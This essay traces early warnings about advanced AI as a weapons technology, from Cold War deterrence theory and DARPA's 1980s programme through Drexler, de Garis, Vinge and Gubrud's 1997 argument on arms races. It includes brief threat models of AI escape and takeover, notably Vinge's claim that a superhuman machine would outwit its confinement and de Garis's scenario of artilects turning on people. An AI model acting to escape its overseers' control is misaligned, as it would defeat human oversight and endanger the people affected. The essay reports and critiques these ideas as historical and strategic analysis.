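# Early Warnings about Advanced AI as a Weapons Technology, Compared with Later Arguments about AI and Great-Power Conflict

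## Deterrence and military computing before the warnings

Between the late 1980s and the mid-2000s, a few engineers, physicists and futurists argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could become a military technology at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Most of them meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be far more capable than the programs of their day and could do the full range of intellectual work people do, including running factories and armies.

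Diplomats and lawyers have since taken up autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Strategists have asked how AI would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. By 2026 much of the dispute concerned superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, and whether states might attack rivals to stop them from building it. Over these four decades writers have disagreed about what would cause the catastrophe, whom to fear, what counts as evidence and how to respond.

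The early authors assumed a good deal of background knowledge, because their readers had lived through the Cold War and knew how nuclear strategists talked. Many also remembered the 1980s, when computer scientists argued publicly over whether to trust a computer with decisions about nuclear missiles.

### What nuclear strategists meant by stability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. It works only if enough of the defender's weapons would survive a first strike. The nuclear analyst James Acton (2013) notes in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that early American war plans relied heavily on striking first. Plans for retaliation began to appear in the late 1950s, when the United States was developing missiles for submarines, which could stay hidden in the ocean and fire after an attack.

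Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which two rivals can each destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, made this ability an official requirement for the United States. A Pentagon summary of his views, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, describes the ultimate deterrent as a plain ability to "destroy the attacker as a viable society". According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), the hope was that mutual vulnerability would leave neither government with enough reason to use nuclear weapons first. Because each side's restraint depends on its own people staying exposed, an effective defence can look like a threat to the other side.

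McNamara tried to explain this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The Soviet Union was putting missile interceptors around Moscow. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, McNamara foresaw a chain of action and reaction in which the United States would respond to the interceptors with more offensive missiles. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. McNamara wanted to protect arms-race stability, a condition in which neither side gains much by building weapons faster than its rival.

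Even states with good intentions can end up in a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Early in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. In Acton's reading, this discovery helped prompt his decision to send missiles to Cuba. The United States saw the missiles as a new danger, and the two governments came close to nuclear war.

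Crisis stability, which concerns a much shorter span of time, is a condition in which neither side gains much by striking first in a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the theory at length in 1960. If whoever shoots first can destroy many of the other side's missiles on the ground, each government has a reason to shoot first. Each also knows that the other has the same reason, which makes waiting look even more dangerous. Two governments that both prefer peace can end up at war this way. Milder versions of this pressure have occurred. In August 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft. Dispersal protects bombers but can also look like preparation for an attack, and Acton adds that moving nuclear forces makes an accidental or unauthorised launch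 more likely.

Some strategists thought the whole theory overrated. Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse objected in 1988 that it treats war as the product of a misunderstanding, as though states attacked mainly because they wrongly expected to be attacked. Acton grants that politics drives most wars but replies that Schelling never denied it. Schelling claimed that once relations are already very bad, the characteristics of the weapons can determine whether war breaks out. Most of the later warnings about AI similarly reason from what a weapon can do to the outbreak of war. That reasoning requires an explanation of why relations would be so bad in the first place, which some of the warnings lack.

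### The quarrel over military computers

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, announced a programme to bring AI to the battlefield. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a budget of $50 million for the 1984 fiscal year, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, with a total of about $600 million over five years. The programme cost about $1 billion from 1983 to 1993, according to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020).

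DARPA made its case with an embarrassing story about a radar. In a recent conflict one army had a computerised radar that tracked aircraft automatically. Its enemy, who owned the same model, sent planes over the horizon in groups of four that suddenly split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost every one of them. Programmers at home needed several days to correct a fault that any human observer could have described in a sentence. DARPA wanted machines that could cope with surprises of this kind on the spot, and it planned three demonstrations:

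- An autonomous land vehicle would find its own way across as much as 50 kilometres of open country, at speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, and report on what it found there.
- A "pilot's associate" would talk with a combat pilot, watch the aircraft's systems and take over routine chores. DARPA also wanted it to carry the tactical advice of more experienced pilots.
- A battle management system for an aircraft carrier group would guess at the enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses and draft the orders once the commander had chosen one.

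The agency acknowledged that existing technology fell far short of what the vehicle needed. To navigate, the vehicle would need an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, with about 6,500 rules and a speed of 7,000 rules a second. Existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 rules a second. Vision would require at least ten billion instructions a second, but the most powerful conventional computers of the day reached only 30 or 40 million.

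Beyond these projects, DARPA imagined "completely autonomous" vehicles on land, at sea and in the air that could carry out distant attack missions. It expected that defence against nuclear missiles would have to rely almost completely on automated systems, because people could not react fast enough. It also presented the programme as good for peace, arguing that better defences against massed armies would make a major war less likely. Some of this was salesmanship. Finn and DuPont report that DARPA's managers included the military applications to satisfy generals and to justify the money to Congress. The plan is therefore better evidence of what the Pentagon would pay for than of what its engineers thought they could build.

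Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that grew out of a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, objected at once. Three of its leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, explained why in an assessment that the magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted. They observed that atomic physics was about 25 years old when it produced a weapon of unprecedented power, and that computer science had now reached the same age. They also argued that DARPA's reasoning was circular: fast battles force commanders to rely on computers, but computers handle surprises badly, so commanders must fall back on people, who cannot keep up without computers. They said DARPA dealt with this by assuming a much better computer.

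Ornstein, Smith and Suchman doubted that such a machine was coming, because war is full of events that nobody foresaw and handling those takes common sense. They wrote that the expert systems of the time had less common sense than a small child. As evidence they cited false alarms in the American missile warning system, which had been set off by a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape mounted on the wrong drive. Each time, people had enough time and judgment to work out that no missiles were coming. They also recalled a Senate hearing of April 1984 on space-based lasers, which might have to fire before anyone could reach the President. When Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the President made a mistake, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, answered that the technology might make that impossible. Biden told Cooper that this answer had convinced him Cooper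 should not run the programme.

The lasers belonged to a separate and much larger project, the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Its best-known critic was David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft programs, who resigned from the project's computing panel in June 1985 and published his reasons. He did not object to weapons work as such, but he told The New York Times (1985), "We wouldn't trust the system if we did build it." *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) argues that software is harder to make reliable than most other engineering products. A small change in the load on a bridge produces a small change in strain, but a large program has an enormous number of separate states, and a trivial difference in input can produce a wildly different result. Programmers therefore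 release software with faults in it and repair the faults as users find them; the Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to do this. A missile shield could not be realistically rehearsed, and the attack itself might last half an hour, leaving little time for repairs.

Parnas did not think AI could make the missile shield's software reliable. The builders of expert systems added a new rule whenever the old rules failed, and ended up with programs that nobody fully understood. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. The shield would also have to tell real warheads from decoys in flight, and there were no human experts at that task whose rules programmers could copy. A year later, in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) concluded that a country that cannot trust its shield cannot give up deterrence.

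Many computer scientists disagreed with the critics, or at least accepted the funding. Finn and DuPont describe broad support for Strategic Computing in the profession, including among researchers at the Xerox laboratory where CPSR began. Parnas's argument is very strong against the missile shield, which the United States never built, because the shield would have had to work the first time anyone used it in earnest. It is much weaker against systems that engineers could test repeatedly, such as a vehicle driven around a test range every day for years or a cockpit assistant that DARPA meant to try out on combat pilots in simulators.

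### From unreliable machines to capable ones

The 1991 war against Iraq changed attitudes towards military computing. American forces fought with guided munitions, stealth aircraft, night vision, satellite reconnaissance and computerised logistics, and they won quickly with few losses. Pentagon planners spoke of a "revolution in military affairs", meaning that sensors, precision weapons and computers together had changed how armies win. The machines seemed to have worked, which was uncomfortable for anyone who had read the critics of the 1980s.

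Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who would argue that AI could end stable deterrence, objected in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that the victory over Iraq had been won in nearly ideal conditions for the new weapons. Iraq was outnumbered, its equipment was a generation old and it had no allies to call on. Its defeat gives little idea of what happens when two countries of similar strength both have the new weapons. The objection is sound, and a contest between equals was the main concern of the AI warnings.

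CPSR and Parnas feared that machines would fail, whereas later writers feared machines that would do what their owners wanted. Better engineering reduces the first danger, such as a radar system mistaking geese for missiles, and until it does, a sensible government keeps people in charge. But it increases the second danger, because a machine that is better at designing and building weapons is a greater threat to the other side, even if its software is proven correct.

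Most of the early warnings joined AI to a second imagined technology, the molecular assembler. This is a hypothetical machine that builds products, including copies of itself, by placing molecules one at a time. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea to a wide public in 1986. Assemblers matter militarily because they could multiply before making weapons. An ordinary factory that makes one missile a day has made thirty after a month. If an assembler and all its copies each made one copy an hour, there would be 2²⁴ machines after a day, or nearly 17 million, provided that energy and raw materials held out. All of them could then switch to making weapons. AI would be needed to help design and direct the machines, because there are too few engineers to direct 17 million of them. A fully automated conventional industry could also build more of itself, though more slowly, so an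 argument about AI and weapons production need not depend on assemblers.

### Five ways to catastrophe

Nearly all the warnings describe mass killing as the outcome, so they are easy to lump together, but they differ on how it would happen. An author may be persuasive about one way and have little useful to say about another.

With assemblers, the route may be faster weapons production. A Cold War missile force took years to build, which gave a rival time to notice and respond. If AI ran the mines, factories and design offices, a state might multiply its arsenal before anyone could respond, and a short head start could decide the outcome. Ordinary governments with no malicious intent could bring this about because each feared coming second.

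Fighting without people removes a different restraint on rulers. Soldiers get tired, refuse orders and die, and their deaths reduce support for the government at home. A ruler with an army of machines could start a war more easily, or turn the army on the population. The machines would need to be good enough to replace troops, but not especially fast or numerous.

DARPA already expected missile defence to leave less time for decisions. The incident with the geese did no harm because somebody had a few minutes to think. As weapons and their computers get faster, governments lose those minutes and hand over decisions they would rather have kept. Reliable machines do not solve this problem, because two automated defences could each respond exactly as designed and together start a war that neither government had chosen.

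War over who gets a technology first can break out before the technology exists. If a government believes that a rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, it may attack while it still can. Strategists call this a preventive attack, as distinct from a pre-emptive attack, which responds to an attack believed to be imminent. The government's belief is enough to prompt a preventive attack, even if the rival's project is ten years from success or would never have worked.

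Cold War deterrence theory mostly does not cover mass destruction by small groups, because it assumes an opponent that can be located and has cities to lose. If AI let a few people do what once took a national laboratory, there might be no target for retaliation. The obvious remedy is to restrict the technology to a few governments, but other governments might then fight to get it.

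## First warnings that states would race for thinking machines, 1986 to 1993

Drexler's 1986 book on molecular assemblers, *Engines of Creation*, is mostly optimistic. Its eleventh chapter, "Engines of Destruction", covers the harm that assemblers and thinking machines could do, and includes an early and fairly complete argument that advanced AI could upset the balance of power between states.

Drexler feared accidents in which escaped assemblers overran the living world or AI systems with the wrong goals pushed people aside. But he warned readers not to let these new dangers distract them from an older one, that governments would use the machines to gain power. Governments have always paid for technology that made them stronger in war, and Drexler pointed out that militaries were already funding molecular technology and AI. He was right about AI, since DARPA's programme was then in its third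 year.

### A lead that arrives in days

Drexler expected AI systems to work as weapon designers, strategists or fighters, depending on their skills. His argument relies mostly on the designers. Engineers often understand the physics of a device well before they have the tools to make it, so they can complete the design in advance, which Drexler called design-ahead. Automated engineering would let a state stockpile plans for new weapons and would also speed the development of the first assembler. AI systems able to build better AI systems would accelerate the work further, with effects he thought hard to foresee. Once an assembler worked, the state would have it copy itself for a few days, then use the copies to build the weapons it had planned. Its military power could grow by orders of magnitude before anyone else had time to react.

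Even a short delay could leave a country far behind. If each assembler copies itself once an hour, a country that starts a day late has a single assembler when its rival has millions. The gap closes when the leader runs out of energy or raw materials, because the follower then needs only about another day to catch up. A government that wanted to benefit from its lead would therefore have to use it almost at once.

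Parnas would have spotted a weakness in design-ahead, which is that nobody can test a weapon before it is built. A government that attacked a nuclear power with such weapons would be risking its own cities on an untested design. Drexler's partial answer was that assemblers could also copy existing weapons in better materials. This is less spectacular, but a very large stock of ordinary missiles would still be frightening.

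Drexler also thought that AI would be useful to governments in ways that nuclear weapons are not, since bombs can only destroy things and are useless for policing. Machines that understood speech could listen to everybody without half the population having to work as eavesdroppers. Intelligent robots could also make the population unnecessary. Rulers have always needed workers, soldiers and officials, but a state could prosper without its people if machines did those jobs and those of engineers and scientists. He thought that a democracy might stop needing bureaucrats and taxpayers, which could be pleasant, but he expected a totalitarian state to kill people on a huge scale.

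His evidence was that totalitarian governments murdered millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century. This shows that such governments will kill, but it is weaker support for the idea that their need for labour restrained them, since they needed labour at the time and killed anyway. The point about soldiers is stronger, because a ruler whose troops refuse to fire on a crowd may fall.

Drexler concluded that "we cannot afford to have an oppressive state take the lead". He thought stopping research at home would not solve the problem, because other countries would continue, and he doubted that governments could enforce a worldwide ban. He therefore recommended that the democracies stay ahead, as politicians and AI companies would again in the 2020s. But hardly any government thinks of itself as oppressive. Soviet leaders would have taken advice that sounded prudent in Washington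 in 1986 as an announcement that the Americans meant to get there first, and they would have had the same reason to hurry.

Five years later Drexler described a race with no oppressive state in it. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which he wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, tells a story about Japan, Europe and the United States developing nanotechnology, the building of things molecule by molecule. AI plays little part in it. An isolated and rather defensive Japan builds the first working device in a government laboratory, without foreign researchers, and keeps the methods quiet. The secrecy barely slows the others. A French laboratory succeeds soon afterwards by a different method, and an American team with Department of Defense money follows a year later. Each keeps its techniques secret in the name of competitiveness.

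Strategists then run war games and keep finding plans that would let the leading power make a safe first move, lethal or not, against all its opponents. Defences seem possible in principle but would not be ready in time. None of the powers is especially hostile, and they have been at peace with one another for years, but they squabble over trade and no longer have a common enemy. Military planners have to consider what a rival could do, whatever it says it intends. The technology arrives as a set of weapons, and several countries quietly prepare to use them first. The story breaks off in mid-sentence, with neither the negotiators nor the engineers ahead.

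The paper calls such a first move pre-emptive, but it would be preventive, since nobody in the story believes that an attack is coming. The paper never fully explains why a government would do this to its allies over a trade quarrel. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, even though it was much more hostile to the Soviet Union than any country in the story is to another. However, it had few bombs at first and could not have counted on an easy victory. The paper's argument depends on the attacker facing no real risk, and no government has ever been in that position against a serious rival.

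### Soldier robots and a world government

Hugo de Garis, an Australian, came to the subject as an AI researcher. He had studied theoretical physics and worked with computers in industry before returning to university in Brussels at 40 to take a doctorate in AI. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), an essay he wrote for a philosophy journal in May 1989, he predicted that engineers would build brain-like computers within one or two generations and that some of these machines, which he called artilects, would become far more intelligent than people.

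Hugo de Garis compared his colleagues with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. He wrote that immediately after the news that the uranium atom could split, very few physicists thought hard about life in a world with nuclear weapons. He feared that AI researchers were rushing ahead in the same way. He also thought an artilect, his term for an artificial intellect, might be worse than an atomic bomb, because a bomb is completely stupid and people control it, whereas an artilect might turn against them.

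The history is more discouraging than de Garis made it sound, because one physicist did think ahead and it did little good. Early in 1939, Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their results on chain reactions secret, but a French team published anyway. The United States then built the bomb largely for fear of a German one, which the Germans were nowhere near completing, so a rival's mostly imaginary progress did a great deal of harm. This supports what de Garis went on to say about armies better than it supports his complaint about thoughtless researchers.

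De Garis's argument about armies takes up only a few sentences. He reasoned that if artilects were 20 to 50 years away, there would probably be no world government able to enforce a ban by then. Military powers would say they could not risk stopping, in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots", and funding would continue until it was too late. He therefore wanted a skeleton world government within a generation. He acknowledged that this might sound naive but argued that global telecommunications and a developing world language made it less so.

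De Garis's argument is missing a step between the soldier robots and the artilects. He accepted that engineers would build machines with some real intelligence that remained totally obedient, and he said those did not worry him. He worried about machines that experiment on their own structure and keep whatever works, as evolution does. After enough changes, nobody could know whether such a machine still cared about people, whatever rules its builders had put in at the start. But an army wants soldiers who follow orders, so a general would surely choose an obedient robot over one that rewrites its own brain, unless the second fought so much better that he felt he had no choice. De Garis needed to show that it would fight that much better, but he did not try to do so in 1989.

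He then went further than most advocates of a ban by asking whether a world government that stopped the research should do so forever. He thought some people would consider it a crime on a cosmic scale to prevent the next stage of evolution. He called them Cosmists, and he called their opponents Terras, later Terrans, because they wanted human beings to remain dominant on Earth. He expected the two groups to fight, and this conflict gradually became the main subject of his work.

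### A war over whether to build

De Garis spent most of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain, and he was open about his mixed feelings toward the work. In a message that Eugene Leitl forwarded to a mailing list in January 1997, de Garis wrote that deep down he was a Cosmist. He offered to collaborate with anyone serious, said that his group already worked with people in Japan, China, the United States and Europe, and added that playing on international rivalries would only speed the rise of Cosmism. He was therefore warning the public about a race while telling colleagues that it helped his cause. This does not make the warning wrong, but it is a reason for caution about his claim that the outcome is inevitable.

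By 2001 de Garis had written a book-length draft, *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), and a printed book followed in 2005. In the draft he recalls that he and millions of others had once expected Japan to be the world's leading economy by 2000. He now expected the United States and China to compete for first place over the next half century, and he wrote that neither country's defence minister could risk letting the other country develop more intelligent soldier robots. This was his earlier argument with China in place of Japan as the rival, a change many Western writers had also made.

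Oddly, in de Garis's draft the rivalry between states delays a ban but does not cause the great war. Household robots become cleverer every year and their owners grow uneasy. Then something goes badly wrong, perhaps a robot poisoning a family's drinks or soldier robots getting out of control. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Japan may refuse to comply, because its economy depends on robots and Korea or China could take its customers. Committed builders move to countries with lax policing, or work in their basements if the equipment is small and cheap enough, and democracies start to spy on their citizens to catch them. Countries with a ban may impose embargoes on those without one. But de Garis thought every country would probably adopt the ban in the end.

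In de Garis's scenario, the governments manage to agree, although his 1989 essay had given good reason to doubt they would, and the catastrophe happens anyway. The Cosmists form a secret society and set up an asteroid colony, disguised as a mining company or perhaps a religious order, where they build artilects and develop weapons to protect themselves. When the Terrans find out, the two sides threaten each other with destruction and then fight. De Garis compares the standoff before the fighting to the nuclear balance of terror between the Americans and the Soviets. He described this part as speculation and invited readers to invent something more realistic.

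*The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2008), a short version of the scenario contributed to the first AGI conference in Memphis, drops the asteroid and brings back the defence ministries. De Garis expected rivalry between China and the United States to entrench Cosmism in those ministries. In the scenario, Terrans assassinate company heads and burn down robot factories. By about the middle of the century there is probably a world government, which de Garis had proposed in 1989 as a way to prevent disaster. The Terrans seize it in a coup and use it to begin killing their opponents.

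Such a war would differ from one between states in ways that matter for preventing it. A state in an arms race wants to build the machine first, but Terrans would fear a machine built by their own army as much as one built by an enemy. Terrans and Cosmists could live in the same street, so neither could easily threaten the other's cities without threatening their own. Perhaps that is why, in his draft, de Garis moved the Cosmists into space, where deterrence works much as it did in the Cold War. It would also be hard to end such a war by compromise. Two states can agree to have 1,000 missiles each, but if a single artilect could exterminate humanity, the Terrans could not agree to let their enemies have one.

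De Garis gives the Terrans a definite line of reasoning for striking first, and he had worked out most of it by 2001:

1. Engineers will have to build artilects by trial and selection, because brains are too complicated to design. Nobody will understand the results well enough to say that they are safe.
2. If artilects did decide to exterminate people, they would do it easily. The Terrans would therefore prefer to kill a few million Cosmists than to risk the lives of billions.
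3. Waiting makes this harder. Once artilects exist, or people have added artilect components to their own brains, human beings will lose any war against them, so the Terrans must attack while they can still win.
4. The Cosmists can follow this argument as well as anyone. They will arm themselves and prepare to hit back quickly.

The second step depends on a comparison of numbers. There were about 6.7 billion people in 2008. If there were one chance in a thousand that artilects would kill them all, the expected loss would be 6.7 million lives, and someone who reasoned only in this way might accept a few million deaths to avoid it. But the comparison fails at the fourth step, because the Terrans can no longer expect a quick purge. De Garis expected the war to kill billions, a figure he got by extending a curve of past war deaths. If it killed three billion, a first strike would save lives on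 average only if the chance of extermination were above about 45 per cent and the war ended the danger for good. In his 2001 draft he doubted that it would, because he thought a new generation of Cosmists would try again after each defeat until they won.

Terrans who followed the argument to its end would therefore have strong reasons not to strike, but they might still do so because of the third step. In the Cold War, a government that put off a decision for a year usually found its enemy about as dangerous as before. Terrans who waited a year would face a stronger enemy, and would know that at some point they would be unable to act at all. This is the most serious idea in the artilect war, and it applies to any group that believes a rival is about to become permanently invincible, even without asteroids or godlike machines.

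De Garis had weak evidence that people would divide so bitterly. He asked audiences at his lectures to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and they usually split about evenly, although he had expected only a tenth to be in favour. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not typical of the public, and raising a hand commits them to nothing. In his own draft, he predicted that most of the public would side with the Terrans out of fear. A conflict between a large majority and a small minority would more likely lead to police raids and prison sentences than to a war between equals.

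Judging by the public record, other researchers were unimpressed. According to the Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis*, Chris Malcolm, another AI researcher, dismissed the scenario as "entertaining science fiction horror stories" that had caught the media's attention. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm (2000) set out to collect arguments against the idea that robots would replace people as the dominant form of life. He called the idea silly and was surprised that so many educated people believed it.

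The same Wiki article counts Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, among the critics because he called the scenario a "hellish nightmare" like the Terminator films. He probably did not mean this as a refutation, since he seems to have thought such machines quite possible and objected to building them. The publisher's description of *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997) presents robots far more intelligent than people as a real prospect and says that the world urgently needs an anti-proliferation treaty. De Garis recalled asking Warwick which side he was on and hearing that he was against building artilects. He wrote that a shiver went up his spine because it reminded him of the early debates among Russian revolutionaries that had ended in civil war.

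Blay Whitby (2000) gave a more careful reply to both men in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*. He granted that a robot takeover was possible in principle but denied that it was inevitable. He argued that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies, so there is no reason to assume that intelligence alone would bring machines to power. He added that no one had explained why machines would want power over people, since acquiring it would take great effort. Malicious people might program machines to want it, but Whitby considered human malice a familiar and separate problem.

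These are good objections to the idea that robots will take over. They are weaker against the idea that people will fight a war over robots, because people fight over what they believe, and the Terrans would only have to believe that the machines might become dangerous. De Garis's political argument is easier to challenge. It requires millions of people who are willing to kill for a philosophical position and a minority well enough armed to fight the rest of the world, and he mostly assumes both.

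### Would a ban only help someone else?

In March 1993 the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a talk at a NASA symposium in Ohio that became much better known than anything by de Garis. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that intelligence greater than human would appear between 2005 and 2030, after which progress would be so fast that nobody could foresee the results. He called this point the Singularity. He did not regard it as certain, since machines might never be able to think, but he said it would happen if it could.

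Vinge thought that governments would press on even if every one of them understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first". He believed that Drexler had been right about how far technology could go, and he repeated Drexler's suggestion that governments might one day decide that they no longer needed citizens. But he disagreed with Drexler's view that people could stay safe by confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them.

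Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year spent planning an escape would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out, even with only the weak form of superhuman intelligence, a humanlike mind running very fast. He also thought that building strict rules into the machine would fail, because rules strong enough to be effective would make it less capable than a machine without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous model.

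De Garis's essay lacked this last point. A general who preferred an obedient robot might still buy the other kind if he expected the enemy to buy it. Vinge gave no evidence, though, that safety rules must weaken a machine so much. Brakes make a car heavier, but a racing driver who removed them would not win. Whether obedience makes a machine weaker or more useful is an engineering question, and the answer could differ from one system to the next.

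The claim that no ban can work rests on several assumptions, including that governments could not reliably detect who was building forbidden machines. If they could, they could punish the cheat, or at least resume their own work before he finished. Vinge did not discuss detection, but he did say that the first self-aware machines would probably need hardware much more powerful than a human brain, because writing the software would involve many false starts. He also reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were 10 to 40 years from matching the brain's power. If so, the first builders would need some of the largest computers in the world, which are expensive and hard to hide. De Garis's basement inventors would come later, when the hardware was cheap. A ban might therefore be fairly easy to enforce at first and become harder to enforce each year.

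Vinge also assumed that thinking machines would give a very large advantage. Governments had already given up some military advantages. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, for much the same reasons that McNamara had given Kosygin over lunch. In January 1993, two months before the symposium, countries began to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans an entire class of weapons and provides for inspections of chemical plants. The 1972 ban on biological weapons supports Vinge better, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret programme. But cheating did not give the Soviets a decisive lead, and most other countries did not follow them.

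The strongest part of Vinge's case is mostly economic. Automation is harder to give up than nerve gas because civilians want it too. A country can renounce chemical weapons and keep the rest of its chemical industry, but if it renounced every advance in automation, it would become poorer each year relative to neighbours that did not, even in peacetime.

Vinge's treatment of fear is the weakest part of his argument. If governments were in deadly fear of the machines, they would share an interest in preventing anyone from building them, and he passed over this very quickly. Suppose a government values being first at A and expects an average loss of L from disaster if the machine is built. If it believes with probability q that someone else will build the machine anyway, holding back reduces its expected loss by only (1 − q)L. Leaving penalties aside, it will build if A is greater than (1 −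 q)L. If L is ten times A, the government will build only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that someone else will.

So competition can lead to different results, because governments have good reason to hold back if they expect others to, but good reason to race if they expect a race. Inspections would encourage restraint by making cheating riskier and giving honest governments less reason to suspect the others. A widespread belief that bans are futile would discourage restraint, so Vinge's prediction could come true partly because people believed it.

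Warwick came close to making a better version of his argument. He spoke of the advantage of every advance in automation, and he expected the final breakthrough to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting a few settings. In that case, governments would choose one slightly better program after another, without ever facing a choice between a prize and a disaster. Each program would be useful, and only the last would be dangerous, which nobody would recognise in time. A common interest in avoiding the disaster is not much help if governments cannot tell how close they are. Under a treaty like the one Warwick wanted, they would have to stop well before the danger point, while the next step still looked profitable and safe.

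## Mark Gubrud's 1997 argument that AI would end stable deterrence

Drexler, de Garis and Vinge all expected governments to race for thinking machines, but none of them worked through what two armed states would do to each other once both had them. Mark Gubrud did so in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which he presented at a conference in Palo Alto in November 1997, according to Petersen and Egan's *Small Security* (2002). He borrowed his method from the Cold War strategists, asking whether the new technologies would reward building first and firing first, and he thought they would reward both.

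Most of the paper is about assemblers, but in a short section on AI near the end, Gubrud claims that most of his points would hold for advanced AI alone, even if assemblers proved unworkable. This claim matters more now than it did in 1997 because AI has advanced a great deal since then. In contrast, Umbrello and Baum wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) that manufacturing with atomic precision did not exist and might not be feasible.

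### A general replacement for the human brain

Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as machines that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They also had to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. The machines did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could do such jobs.

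This is the earliest known use of the term, though others often get the credit. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits the AI researchers Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss with coining it in 2002 as a book title. But Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and his co-editor thought their working title, "Real AI", too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". A few years later somebody showed Goertzel the 1997 paper. He acknowledged it and asked readers to tell him of any earlier use.

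Gubrud used the term first, but it seems to have spread from Legg's suggestion. Later definitions mostly dropped the military part. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* describes AGI as adaptive systems with the cognitive abilities typical of humans, without mentioning mines or battles. Gubrud's wording still appears in collections of definitions, such as the one in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

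### Why several countries would arrive together, and quarrel

Gubrud expected a race for assemblers to start when success looked about five years away. He thought it had not yet begun, because nobody was close. Until then, sceptics would keep budgets small and researchers would have to support their work with useful products, so the industry would develop in several countries at once. Getting there a few years early would be very expensive, so countries unable to afford a Manhattan Project might still finish only slightly behind. He expected the United States, Japan and Europe to lead and Russia, China, India and Israel to join in.

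Gubrud also explained why these countries might become enemies, which the story by Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit did not fully do. Once machines could make almost anything from local materials, countries would trade less and most people would lose their wages. Governments would have less reason to care about a stable world order, and frightened populations might turn to demagogues. The same machines would make it worthwhile to exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space, whose ownership was unsettled. Gubrud thought disputes over these places were the most likely to divide even democracies and old allies.

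Gubrud's argument about trade is doubtful. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until the summer of 1914, so trade is a weaker guarantee of peace than he assumed, and losing it might matter less. The argument also depends on assemblers. A robot factory would still need copper and cobalt from wherever the ore is found, so countries with AI but no assemblers might trade as much as ever, though they might also fight over the mines.

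### The arithmetic of starting late

Gubrud thought that a mature assembler might copy itself in about fifteen minutes, and that a country with such machines could turn all the materials and energy available to it into weapons in as little as a day. Early versions would be slower and would need vats of fluid and special ingredients. But with any self-copying machine, he reasoned, a country that falls one generation of copying behind its rival ends up outnumbered by about two to one.

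If production doubles every period T and one side starts a time d later than the other, the early side has 2^(d/T) times as many machines. If T is fifteen minutes, a country that starts an hour late is four doublings behind, so its rival has 16 times as many machines.

As in Drexler's race, the lead would disappear soon after the leader ran out of materials, but Gubrud thought that a margin of only a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. If a cautious government heard at midnight that a rival might have started, and spent an hour checking, it could be outnumbered 16 to 1 by the time it was sure. It would be safer to start at midnight without checking, and safer still to have started an hour before the warning came.

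Gubrud admitted that factories run by AI would probably copy themselves much more slowly than assemblers, but he gave no figure. Suppose an economy of such factories doubled its output every year, far faster than China's economy, which took roughly seven years to double at growth of about 10 per cent a year. A country that started a month late would face a rival with 2^(1/12), or about 1.06, times its output, and no country would start a war over a 6 per cent advantage.

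By the same formula, a country falls behind by a ratio R after a delay of T × log₂R. If "a few to one" means three to one, that delay is about 1.6 doubling times.

| Time to double production | Delay that leaves a country outnumbered 3 to 1 | Delay that leaves it outnumbered 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 38 hours | 4 days |
| 1 month | about 7 weeks | 4 months |
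| 1 year | 19 months | 4 years |

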